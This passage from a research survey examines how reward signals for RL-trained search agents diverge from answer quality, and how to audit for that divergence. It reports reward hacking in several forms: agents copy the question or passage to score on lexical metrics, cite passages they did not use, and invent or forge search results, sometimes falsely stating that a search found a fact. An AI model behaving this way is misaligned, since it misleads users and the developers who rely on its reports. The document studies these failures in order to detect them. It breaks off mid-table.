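Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the wrong-answer penalty $\lambda$ in groups that contain only abstentions and wrong answers. With one abstention and four wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, whether $\lambda$ is 0.001 or 10. Such groups are common on hard questions, so even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly towards abstaining on them. With standard GRPO and $\lambda=0.1$, the model was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within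 50 steps. Without the division, changing $\lambda$ adjusted how often the model abstained.

### Does partial credit help?

Another drawback of exact match is that a small model rarely earns it. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested how much this matters by changing only the reward. They used GRPO with groups of five to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. The three rewards were exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a properly formatted answer that shared no words with the reference. They trained the model on each reward with three random seeds and tested the results on seven question sets.

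| Training reward | Average exact match | Unfinished rollouts | Exact match when finished after two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 22.8% | 0.386 |
| Token F1 | 0.305 | 12.7% | 0.378 |
| Token F1 with floor | 0.307 | 5.0% | 0.341 |

The first column of results covers all seven question sets, using the best model from the first 180 training steps of each run. The other two columns cover the four sets of multi-step questions. All three rewards improved the model, which scored only 0.092 before training. But training on exact match gave the lowest exact-match score for all three seeds.

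Jayadas and colleagues suspect that tied groups are the cause. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If every rollout had a 5% chance, 77% of groups of five would fail completely, and the model would learn nothing from those questions. Token F1 separates many of these failures by giving some of them partial credit. The researchers didn't record how often groups tied, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, larger groups might also help, because at a 5% chance only 44% of groups of 16 would fail completely.

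The table shows that the model trained on exact match scored lower because it left more rollouts unfinished. It ran out of turns or never wrote a usable answer almost twice as often as the model trained on plain token F1. When it did finish, it was right about as often as the others. Under exact match, a wrong answer and an unfinished rollout both score 0, so the model gains nothing from finishing unless it's right. In the longest runs, the model trained on token F1 cut its searches from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while the one trained on exact match still made 6.2.

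Three runs of one very small model are too few to be conclusive. If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last in all three one time in 27. That chance rises to one in nine if the researchers would have drawn a similar conclusion about any reward that came last every time. They also chose the best version of each model using the same questions they used to report its score. Exact match may take longer to work. With more training, one of its three runs reached 0.318, above the matching run with the floor (0.309) but below the one with plain token F1 (0.352).

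The floor, which gives 0.1 to wrong answers in the right format, also caused a small divergence between reward and exact matches, making training reward a misleading way to compare the models. In the same set of runs, it produced the highest training reward of the three, with a peak of 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training, at 20.5%. Plain token F1 peaked at a reward of 0.314 and an exact-match rate of 21.9%. At the start, all three models matched the reference equally often, but the reward with the floor was already two and a half times the exact-match reward because it included partial credit and the 0.1 floor.

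Other researchers disagree about whether token F1 is the better reward. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports that with a 7-billion-parameter model, token F1 gave better results than exact match or cover exact match, with an average improvement of up to 52.6% over exact match. *Can David Beat Goliath?* reports the opposite, with an F1-based reward lowering exact match scores on all six of its question sets.

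Xu and colleagues also found that training on token F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when they evaluated the models on token F1. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.471 after training on F1 and 0.496 after training on exact match. The F1-trained model did worse because its training collapsed and it stopped giving answers. Its overall score fell sharply each time it answered a smaller share of the questions, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same.

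This differs from sensible abstention, which would depend on the evidence and should raise accuracy on the questions the model still answers. Xu and colleagues explain the collapse by the fact that missing and wrong answers both score 0, so the model drifts into the simpler behaviour of not answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same tie exists under exact match. If anything, token F1 should favour answering, since wrong answers often earn partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse with plain token F1 and say its trigger is still unknown.

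Agents may learn to stop answering even without a token F1 reward. In one of Xu and colleagues' exact-match runs, the prompt required the model to reason before every action. Late in training, the model filled its output with empty reasoning markers and then refused to answer questions it had been able to answer before. The unfinished rollouts of the 0.8-billion-parameter model look rather similar. Any reward that scores a missing answer the same as a wrong one probably allows this failure, and other details of the training likely determine whether it happens.

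Xu and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting 0.1 if the model gave no answer and another 0.1 if it never searched.

| Training reward (7-billion-parameter model) | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| Token F1 with the two penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |

The 3-billion-parameter model also did best with the penalties. However, Yang and colleagues discouraged guessing by making a wrong answer score worse than none, and the penalty for not answering does the reverse. The model could still avoid this penalty by writing "I don't know" as its answer, but a guess would never score less and might score more. The model can easily avoid the other penalty with one pointless search. Neither problem shows up in the results, because the test questions all have answers and the scores don't depend on whether the model needed its searches.

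### Copying the question

Text matching is much less reliable when the answers are whole paragraphs. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed this in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, before anyone was training search agents like today's. They used ELI5, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The standard score was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps.

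Two strategies that don't answer the question were tested to see how low a meaningful score could be. One repeated the question five times, and the other gave a random answer from the training data.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system with retrieval | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system with retrieval | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
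| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than both earlier systems, because a good answer usually mentions the same things as the question and longer texts tend to score higher. Even the two most similar human answers to each question scored only 26.2 against each other, about six points more than a repeated question.

Krishna and colleagues asked people to compare their system's answers with human answers, because the system had scored higher. The judges preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, and the rest were ties. They often knew little about the subject and found correctness hard to assess, but they noticed that one of the two answers tended to wander off topic.

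ROUGE-L was misleading even though none of these systems had trained on it as a reward. An agent trained on it could gain a lot by repeating the question. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that Krishna and colleagues examined no other automatic scores, so the experiment is evidence against ROUGE, not against automatic grading in general.

### Copying the passage

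A developer can grade an answer without a reference answer by comparing it with the retrieved text. Language models often act as the judges, checking whether the passages support the answer and whether it addresses the question. Running a judge on every rollout is expensive, so a developer can instead reward word overlap as a cheaper proxy for what the judge would measure.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) used GRPO and a related algorithm, GDPO, to train models that answer questions from supplied passages. The training used inexpensive lexical rewards, which score an answer by its wording rather than its meaning. The answers didn't reliably improve, and the models learned to copy the passages word for word.

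A reward for matching text can favor copying a passage over answering the question. Suppose the question is "Does the Danube flow through the capital of Slovakia?" and the passage reads "The Danube flows through Bratislava, the capital of Slovakia." If the reward is the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage, the correct answer "Yes" scores 0 and a copy of the passage scores 1. A judge that checks only whether the passage supports the answer would also accept the copy, since every passage supports itself.

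Nagori found this copying in three model families, on both a general and a biomedical question set, and under every tested reward weighting that gave credit for overlap with the passages. The models also copied from papers published after their training data ended, so they must have taken the text from the passages, not from memory.

A capped penalty for bad formatting, a common defence, made the copying worse. Nagori tested the penalty and cleaning, separately and together, in six matched sets of runs. Cleaning presumably means removing unwanted text before scoring. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 for cleaning alone.

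There are at least two plausible reasons for this. Sentences from a published paper are usually well formed, so the penalty may have discouraged other ways of raising the overlap without discouraging copying. Many rollouts may also have reached the maximum penalty. When every rollout in a group has the same penalty, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average, so only differences in the overlap reward remain.

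To test whether copying harmed the answers, Nagori used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. An answer counted only if the model stated it itself, so a copied passage that implied "yes" did not count. The models' average score fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21 after. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9.

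Accuracy on this test fell when copied text replaced the answer, so a much lower score doesn't mean that the models had become worse at understanding biomedical papers. When a model gave its answer before copying the passage, accuracy didn't fall, and the main harm was that the user had to read past the extra text. Some models instead repeated the question inside a labelled part of the output, which didn't reduce accuracy either.

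The copying also distorted the evaluation. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved text, uses a language model to score faithfulness. It returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original models' answers to the same questions. The average over the scored answers can still be high. If 35% of answers have no score and the rest average 0.95, the reported average is 0.95, but it would be about 0.62 if missing scores counted as zero.

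## Does the agent use what it retrieves?

An agent can rely too much on retrieved text, as when it copies a passage, or too little. For the Slovak question, it might find both gold passages but answer "Danube" from memory. If it still cites the passages, its evidence coverage and exact match are both 1, the same as for an agent that worked out the answer by reading them.

A user who opens those citations will find the answer there, so the citations do no harm in this case. But people usually take a citation to mean that the answer came from the source and that a different source would have led to a different answer, neither of which is true when an agent answers from memory. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive last month. An agent might retrieve the announcement but name the old chief executive from memory and cite the announcement, which would make the wrong answer look as though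 someone had checked it.

### How often answers come from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) distinguish correct citations, where the passage supports the claim, from faithful ones, where the passage also influenced the claim. They tested for this influence by replacing a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original value had answered from memory.

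The test covered six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Wikipedia questions. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims it could classify came from memory, and larger models in the same family relied on memory more. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of remembered claims, about as often as to claims from the passages.

The rates depended on how implausible the false date was. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Some of the larger figure is probably sensible disbelief, since a model has to read an absurd date to reject it. The model also usually read the passage even when it knew the answer. It could give the date without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

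None of these models had been trained as search agents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*) compared three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with the original 7-billion-parameter model they were all trained from. Every model got the same five passages and had to cite one for each sentence of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the original model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model cited that summary instead.

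On Natural Questions, the original model's citations moved in this way for 14.0% of claims, and the search agents' for 12.8% to 14.7%. No agent did measurably better than the original model on any of four question sets, and R-Search did worse on one. The study could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points, and the agents didn't run their own searches. The results show that citations can follow wording, but not that the answers came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contained words from the claim, so a model that cites it might just be following instructions.

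It isn't surprising that outcome-only training doesn't correct this, since it favours reading over remembering only where the two lead to different answers. Suppose that, of 100 training questions, the passages and the model's memory both give the right answer to 50, only the passages to 20, only memory to 5, and neither to the remaining 25. An agent that always follows the passages gets 70 right, and one that always follows its memory gets 55. The training signal for reading comes from the 20 questions where only the passages are right, and is partly offset by the 5 where only memory is. On the 50 where both are right, the reward is the same whichever the agent follows. Questions about well-known Wikipedia articles probably produce many such ties.

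### Tool-call hacking

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a form of reward hacking they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers although its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. They expect search tools to be more vulnerable to this than calculators or code, whose output usually goes straight into the answer, where a mistake is easy to see.

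The first of two signs they look for is that the agent comes to rely on a few tools. The researchers retrained DeepResearcher, an agent rewarded for correct formatting and correct answers, with a larger set of tools. The resulting agent, DeepResearcher+, made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads whole pages. This is weak evidence by itself, because web search may have been the most useful tool, and an agent that reads only search snippets can still depend on them.

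The other sign is that the reasoning or the answer stays the same when someone alters the search results. This sign is much closer to the definition. When the researchers replaced the text of the results with the word "content", DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. The researchers present this as a typical example, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

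Their remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, makes the agent declare which evidence it is using and then tests the declaration. Each search result has an identifier. Before the agent reasons about the results, it must write whether they were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the ones it relies on. A step earns +1 if the tags are well formed, the list is consistent with the verdict, and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could earn +1 at every step by always writing "yes" and citing one of the returned identifiers at random.

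A further reward makes that harder. The training program picks a step with a valid citation and changes the evidence. If the agent had written "yes", the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how likely the model now is to write "yes". With $q$ as the probability before the change and $q'$ as the probability after it, the reward is

$$q-q'$$

so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent had written "no", the program replaces one of the results with a passage that looks relevant but may be false, and the reward is $q'-q$.

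This tests the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) separates three links in a search agent's work: each query should follow from the agent's reasoning, the reasoning should use the results, and the answer should follow from what the agent has gathered. Proof-of-Use tests part of the second link. An agent could learn to judge accurately whether a passage is relevant and still take its answer from memory. The "no" case also rewards the agent for accepting invented text, which seems risky because repeated false claims easily mislead search agents.

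The last part of the reward concerns the answer, and it shifts gradually from support to correctness. A language model scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer ($R_{\text{support}}$) and how well the answer agrees with the reference ($R_{\text{correct}}$). The two combine as

$$R_a=\alpha R_{\text{support}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{correct}},\qquad \alpha=\sigma\big(\kappa(\tau-\bar c)\big)$$

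where $\bar c$ is a running average of correctness, $\tau$ a threshold, $\kappa$ the sharpness of the change and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. While average correctness is below the threshold, support counts for more than half. Once it rises above the threshold, correctness counts for more. The final reward is the average of the citation, evidence-change and answer rewards, or −1 if the format is invalid. When the researchers removed the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed.

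The support score is the RAGAS faithfulness metric, which copying can distort. An answer from memory can also get a perfect score if a cited passage agrees with it. Abbas and colleagues tested several models that check whether a passage supports a claim, though not RAGAS itself. They found that the models were no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from claims based on the passages. They conclude that any such check has this limitation, which is true when the passage agrees with the remembered answer. But in their test the altered passages no longer contained the remembered date, so a better checker should have detected at least some of the contradictions.

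Proof-of-Use produced more correct answers than DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools. A language model judged 67.2% of its HotpotQA answers correct, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher+. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-step questions, the scores were 78.0% and 67.4%. On five question sets that neither agent had trained on, Proof-of-Use led by 4 to 9 points. Its lead was smaller on all seven sets when the researchers measured token F1 instead, possibly because its training had rewarded a judge's score.

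Proof-of-Use also began by imitating demonstrations from GPT-5, which DeepResearcher+ did not. Training on the demonstrations alone gave only 45.5% and 41.9% on the two main sets, so it can't explain the result, though it may have given reinforcement learning a better start. The gains fit the idea that an agent answers better when it uses its evidence, but they measure only correctness, which can improve without the agent depending more on what it retrieves.

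### Invented evidence

Some agents report evidence that doesn't exist. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Search-R1 was asked where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase. It searched once and got three passages about the background, the date and the ratification, none of which named the place. It then wrote that the search results showed the signing took place in Paris. Paris is correct, so the agent gets full reward under exact match despite its false report of what the search found. When asked which of two films came out first, the same agent found information about only one, made up the year 1978 for the other, and got the answer wrong.

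An agent can also forge its search results. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, a 3-billion-parameter agent that looks up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Part of its reward depends on whether a correct answer appears anywhere in the information it retrieved. The agent learned to use the database when trained with GRPO, but when trained with PPO it learned to write its own "retrieved" results in the expected format.

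In one example, the question was who directed the film *Inception*. A real lookup returns Christopher Nolan. The agent's invented lookup returned Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan, and its answer named the last four as co-directors. A retrieval reward that requires only one correct name does not penalize the extra names.

The agent answered 59.6% of one set of questions correctly when trained with PPO and 82.8% when trained with GRPO. The PPO run also left out the rewards for individual steps. Removing those rewards under GRPO lowered accuracy to 69.3%, so PPO accounts for only part of the difference. A developer could prevent this kind of forgery by computing the retrieval reward from the database's own log, which the agent can't write to. That wouldn't stop an agent from misreporting genuine results, as Search-R1 did with the Louisiana Purchase.

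*Search Engines Never Say No* shows how often an agent can claim to have found something that no search returned. In its experiment, the search tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable. This message made the Qwen3 models abstain almost every time, but Search-R1 still abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions. It searched more, going from 2.9 to 4.6 searches per question on Natural Questions. In 72% of the rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, it claimed such a finding in its reasoning. After four of these messages in a row, it once wrote that it had "found out" that Laertes's father is Polonius, which is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet* but was not in any search result.

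*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which covers many kinds of tools, also reports that whether agents make up results depends most on whether the tool signals its failure. Search-R1 seems to be an exception. During its training, the search engine always returned passages, and the reward never favoured admitting that the answer was missing.

### Keeping memory and search results apart

*SOAR* tries to make the agent's use of memory visible. Each time the agent searches, the software also gives the query to the same model, without the rest of the rollout, and asks it to list the relevant facts it remembers. The agent receives these facts labelled as internal and the search results labelled as external. Before answering, it must declare which source it is using. It earns 1 for an exact match, 0.2 for correct formatting, and 0.1 if its answer is consistent with the source it declared.

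To measure fabrication, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each agent's reasoning or answer depended on facts in the information it had received. People checked 200 of these judgements and agreed with 197. The figures below are for 3-billion-parameter models.

| Fabrication rate | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 7.57% | 24.14% |
| *SOAR* without the source reward | 6.75% | 2.75% | 10.79% |
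| *SOAR* | 4.05% | 1.34% | 6.92% |

Fabrication fell by 74.8% overall, and average exact match over seven question sets rose from 0.372 to 0.414. However, the judge's instructions referred to everything in the information block, which in *SOAR* also holds the remembered facts. Unless the researchers removed those facts first, an answer taken entirely from memory would count as fabricated for Search-R1 but not for *SOAR*. Separating the two lists alone accounts for about 9 of the 12 points of improvement, which is what relabelling would produce. But the agent also searched more as training went on, so relabelling probably isn't the whole explanation.

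The source reward doesn't favour search results over memory either. An agent that declares "internal" and repeats a remembered fact gets the same 0.1 as one that declares "external" and uses a passage. The agent is rewarded for disclosing its source rather than for using the evidence, and disclosure is perhaps the more realistic aim.

Huang, Tang and colleagues also replaced the correct evidence with misleading text for 5% of the training questions, all of which the model could answer from memory. An agent can earn reward on these questions by ignoring what it retrieves. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.08% to 18.23%, while *SOAR*'s rose only from 4.05% to 4.38%.

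### Is a correct answer from memory good enough?

A reasonable objection to requiring evidence for every answer is that the agent would withhold some correct ones. Someone who asks which river flows through Bratislava wants to know the river, and "Danube" is just as correct when the agent recalls it from memory.

The refusal experiment in *Search Engines Never Say No* lets us estimate this loss. The researchers removed the evidence and checked that no passage shown to the agents contained the answer, so any correct answer must have come from memory. The table averages results over the two question sets. Its rows don't all add up to 100% because some rollouts ended without an answer.

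| Evidence removed | Correct from memory | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 51% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told to abstain without evidence | 26% | 47% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32% | 41% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, told to abstain without evidence | 28% | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, search tool reports failure | 1% | 5% | 94% |

Telling Opus 5.5 to abstain reduced its correct answers by about 16 points and its wrong answers by only 4. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Sonnet 5.5, the instruction prevented about twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. The message from the search tool reduced Qwen3-8B's correct answers by 3 points and its wrong answers by 77, so almost any user would be better off with it. Grading by string matching counts some correct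 answers as wrong, which makes abstention look somewhat better than it is.

So the objection has some force for the strongest models and very little for small ones, which include most of the search agents that researchers have studied. It also has less force for harder questions, where memory helps less and search matters more. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at 366 difficult questions on which some agents had found the gold evidence and others hadn't. The agents that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2% of the time.

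Even Opus 5.5 was wrong more often than right when it answered without evidence. A user who can't tell these answers from sourced ones has to either check or trust them all. In medicine or law, where people often need the source as much as the answer, a correct answer with an irrelevant citation may be of little use.

An agent that depends strictly on retrieved text repeats whatever errors the text contains. Abbas and colleagues found a better response to conflicting information in about a quarter of the test records from the 14-billion-parameter model. In those records, the model reported the false date in the passage, gave the date it remembered, and objected that the source appeared to be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did this only once.

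It might therefore be better to require that an agent not present an answer from memory as if it came from a source. The agent could answer "The Danube, from memory; I found no source for this", which keeps the correct answer and tells the user what to check. But exact match would score that sentence 0, and token F1 would score it lower than "Danube" alone, so training on either reward favors leaving the warning out.

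## How can the divergence be detected?

The reward can rise whether an agent is finding better evidence or exploiting the scoring rule, so a developer needs other measurements to tell the two apart. A sensible order is to check whether the answers have improved, then look for the reason, and then have people read a sample of rollouts.

To illustrate these steps, suppose a developer trains a search agent with answer containment as the reward and tests it on 1,000 fresh questions before and after training. Containment rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but the share of correct answers rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

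### Plot the reward against answer quality

The developer should measure answer quality at regular intervals during training, using human graders or an LLM judge that checks whether each answer is correct and supported, and plot the results next to the reward. The developer must not use this measure in training, even to choose when to stop, because picking the version with the best score is a mild way of optimising that score. The measure must also have different faults from the reward. Exact match and token F1 share most of their faults, so plotting one against the other would reveal little.

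Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting in which the correct reading of the plot is known. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical tasks, with a language model as the judge. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a feature they had chosen, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. One model scored 42.8 on a medical test before training and 36.1 afterwards, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus.

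In the six cases, the divergence began between step 68 and step 478, so a developer who checked only at step 100 would have missed four of them. The model exploited a feature sooner if, early in training, the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. If this holds for search agents, tricks that resemble good searching, such as retrieving more passages, may be among the first to appear.

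In the hypothetical audit, the reward rises by 20 points and quality by 2, and even the 2-point gain could be chance. If 70 questions went from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, the net gain would be 20 questions, with a standard error of about 11.

The plot doesn't show what causes the difference. The agent may be gaming containment, or it may be retrieving much better evidence but reading too poorly to use it. A developer would fix these two problems in quite different ways.

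### Find out what the agent already knew

In a closed-book run, the model answers the same questions without a search engine. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained 3-billion-parameter model answered 14% of Natural Questions correctly without search, 21% of 2WikiMultihopQA and only 3% of MuSiQue. Memory can therefore explain very few of that model's correct answers on MuSiQue, but it could explain a substantial share on the other two sets.

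The developer should run this test before and after training, since training can change how well a model states what it remembers. A separate prompt that asks for a direct answer is safer than disabling the search tool, because an agent trained to search may invent results when it gets none.

A correct closed-book answer shows only that the agent could have answered from memory. A wrong one is weak evidence that the agent got its answer from the search results, because the model might get the question right on another attempt, or a passage on the right subject might prompt it to recall a fact that the passage doesn't state.

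In the invented audit, the agent answers 35% of the questions correctly without searching, both before and after training, so it could write many answers into its queries from memory. To test for this, the developer removes such answers from the queries and searches again, as Jiang and colleagues did with DeepRetrieval. With the cleaned queries, containment is 0.58 before training and 0.62 after, so only 4 points of the 20-point gain remain.

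Removing injected answers from queries is harder when an agent searches several times. Its second query may contain a name because the first search returned it, which is good practice. Only answers that appear in neither the question nor the earlier results should count as injected. Changing the first query also changes what the agent reads next, so the developer has to let the agent continue from the cleaned query rather than rescore the old queries one by one.

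Removing words can also damage a query for reasons unrelated to injection. A reasonable control is to delete unimportant phrases of similar length from other queries and measure how far containment falls. The 16 points that depend on injection may include some guesses that led to real evidence.

### Delete or alter the evidence

To test whether the answers depend on the gold passages, Cheng and colleagues stopped each rollout just before the answer, deleted everything the agent had retrieved, and had the model answer from what was left. They kept the agent's reasoning, which may already have stated the answer, so the test could have missed some real dependence on the passages. But deleting the reasoning as well gave the same result in at least 93% of cases. The test could also overstate the dependence, because a rollout with its search results removed is unusual text, and that alone might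 change the answer.

Replacing a fact, instead of deleting it, avoids leaving a gap in the text. *Search-G1* did this for rollouts in which the agent had searched and answered correctly. On Natural Questions, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model kept its original answer 6.9% of the time. A version of Search-R1, trained with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for answering directly, did so 4.9% of the time. By this measure, training on outcomes had not made the agent rely more on memory. But the measure excludes wrong answers and questions the agent answered without searching.

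When a passage is altered to test whether a model relies on it, many answers give neither the altered fact nor the original. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in the passages for each of 300 questions and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer from those passages alone. In one case, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. The models gave the altered fact in 47–51% of their answers and the original in only 1–3%. They refused or said the evidence was insufficient in 5–25%, and another 16–32% were irrelevant or otherwise unusable. An audit that treated every changed answer as proof of reliance on the passages would wrongly count most of these failures.

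Selvam and Ghosh rewrote every supplied passage that stated or implied the fact. Testing a search agent this way requires rewriting such passages across the whole collection and then running a new search, because the agent may otherwise find the original fact elsewhere. If the developer deletes the evidence, the agent should abstain. If the developer alters it, the agent can follow the new version or point out a conflict, but it clearly fails if it repeats the old answer and cites the new passage. Ma and colleagues' evidence replacement in Proof-of-Use would not detect that failure directly because it doesn't test the answer.

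### Compare accuracy at equal coverage

If the agent retrieves more evidence after training but doesn't answer better, it may be using the evidence less well. The natural check is to compare accuracy before and after training among rollouts with the same coverage. Huang and colleagues did this for two training methods, but cautioned that the groups they compared contained different questions.

This can make the comparison badly misleading. In the invented audit, accuracy on questions whose passages contained the reference answer rose from 55% before training to 64% after, even though the agent had not learned to use its evidence better. Separating the questions by how their retrieval results changed shows this. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that if a question's passages contained the reference answer before training, they still do afterward.

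| Questions | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit both before and after training | 600 | 330 | 330 |
| New hit that depends on an injected answer | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| New hit without an injected answer | 40 | 2 | 22 |
| No hit before or after | 200 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 520 |

The agent already answered the 160 questions in the second row correctly from memory. After training, it also wrote those answers into its queries, which moved the questions into the group with hits and raised that group's average. On the 600 questions with a hit both before and after training, accuracy stayed at 55%. All of the improvement came from the 40 questions where the agent found the answer without writing it into a query. So the agent was mostly rewarded for answers it already knew, but it also became slightly better at searching.

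The developer can compare two versions of the agent more fairly by testing them on the same questions or by giving them the same passages. Matching the number of passages also helps, because an agent answering from three passages that contain all the evidence has an easier job than one answering from fifty, even though their coverage is equal.

### Watch the logs

Some warning signs cost almost nothing to record at every step of training. The earlier cases suggest at least five:

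- Answer length, which grew when cover exact match rewarded extra words.
- The share of each answer that the agent copied from its passages, which Nagori found rising under rewards for word overlap.
- Repeated words within a query, as in the PubMed searches that named the same condition many times.
- The variety of tools the agent uses.
- The share of outputs that the grader fails to score.

Tool variety can be a single number. If $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$, then

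$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

equals the number of tools when the agent uses them all equally, and 1 when it uses only one. For the agent of Ma and colleagues that made 94.6% of its calls to web search, it is about 1.1. For unscored outputs, a developer can calculate the average twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes. The true average lies somewhere between the two results.

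These numbers show that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is bad. Answers may get longer, for example, because they have become more complete. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole and another on problems without it. Reasoning length and drift from the original model changed in much the same way in both, so neither measure revealed which model was cheating.

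A fixed list also covers only the tricks someone has thought of. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built an agent that reads training logs, compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and then looks for the step where the shortcut began. The agent had access to the reward but not to the planted feature. In all six runs with a known divergence, its best version placed the start inside or close to the reference range, with a combined error of 11 steps, compared with 80 for the best general coding agent. Two monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six runs, perhaps because a slightly odd answer seems normal unless it is compared with earlier ones.

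### Read a sample

People can notice behaviour that nobody thought to measure. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of rollouts, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one case with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing one,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of rollouts with the behaviour | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

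A few people can reasonably review a sample of 149, which will probably include at least one case of anything that happens one time in fifty. The sample is too small to measure the rate well, since a single case among 149 is compatible with any true rate from about 0.02% to 3.7%.

The calculation assumes that readers always recognise the behaviour. If they notice only half of the cases, finding a 2% behaviour takes 299 rollouts. Readers need to see the queries and passages as well as the answer, and they shouldn't know which rollouts come from the trained agent. Each rollout should come from a different question, since several attempts at one question tend to go wrong in the same way. Reading a second sample of rollouts with high reward and a low quality measure is a faster way to find tricks, but it gives no estimate of how common they are.

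Human reading can change the result of an audit. In *Search-G1*, people judged that the evidence supported 84.2% of the correct answers for which the agent had searched. On one set of 600 questions, they found that 36.0% of the Search-G1 agent's answers were both correct and supported, compared with 35.5% for an agent trained with GPT-5 as its judge, which is no real difference. The Search-G1 agent had a clearer lead in the automated tests with replaced facts, but these covered only answers that were originally correct, so each agent was tested on a different set of questions.

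### Can the independent measure be trusted?

A developer who wants to grade thousands of answers at every stage of training will usually need an LLM judge. The judge's mistakes can hide a divergence or make answers appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose the judge in the invented audit accepted 15% of wrong answers before training and 19% after. The measured share of correct answers would then rise by 2 points even if the true share stayed at 50%.

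LLM judges can accept replies that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model had begun to write only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct even though it had been given the reference answer. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten empty or generic replies. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted the replies on one set of general questions.

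| Judge | Average over ten replies | Worst reply |
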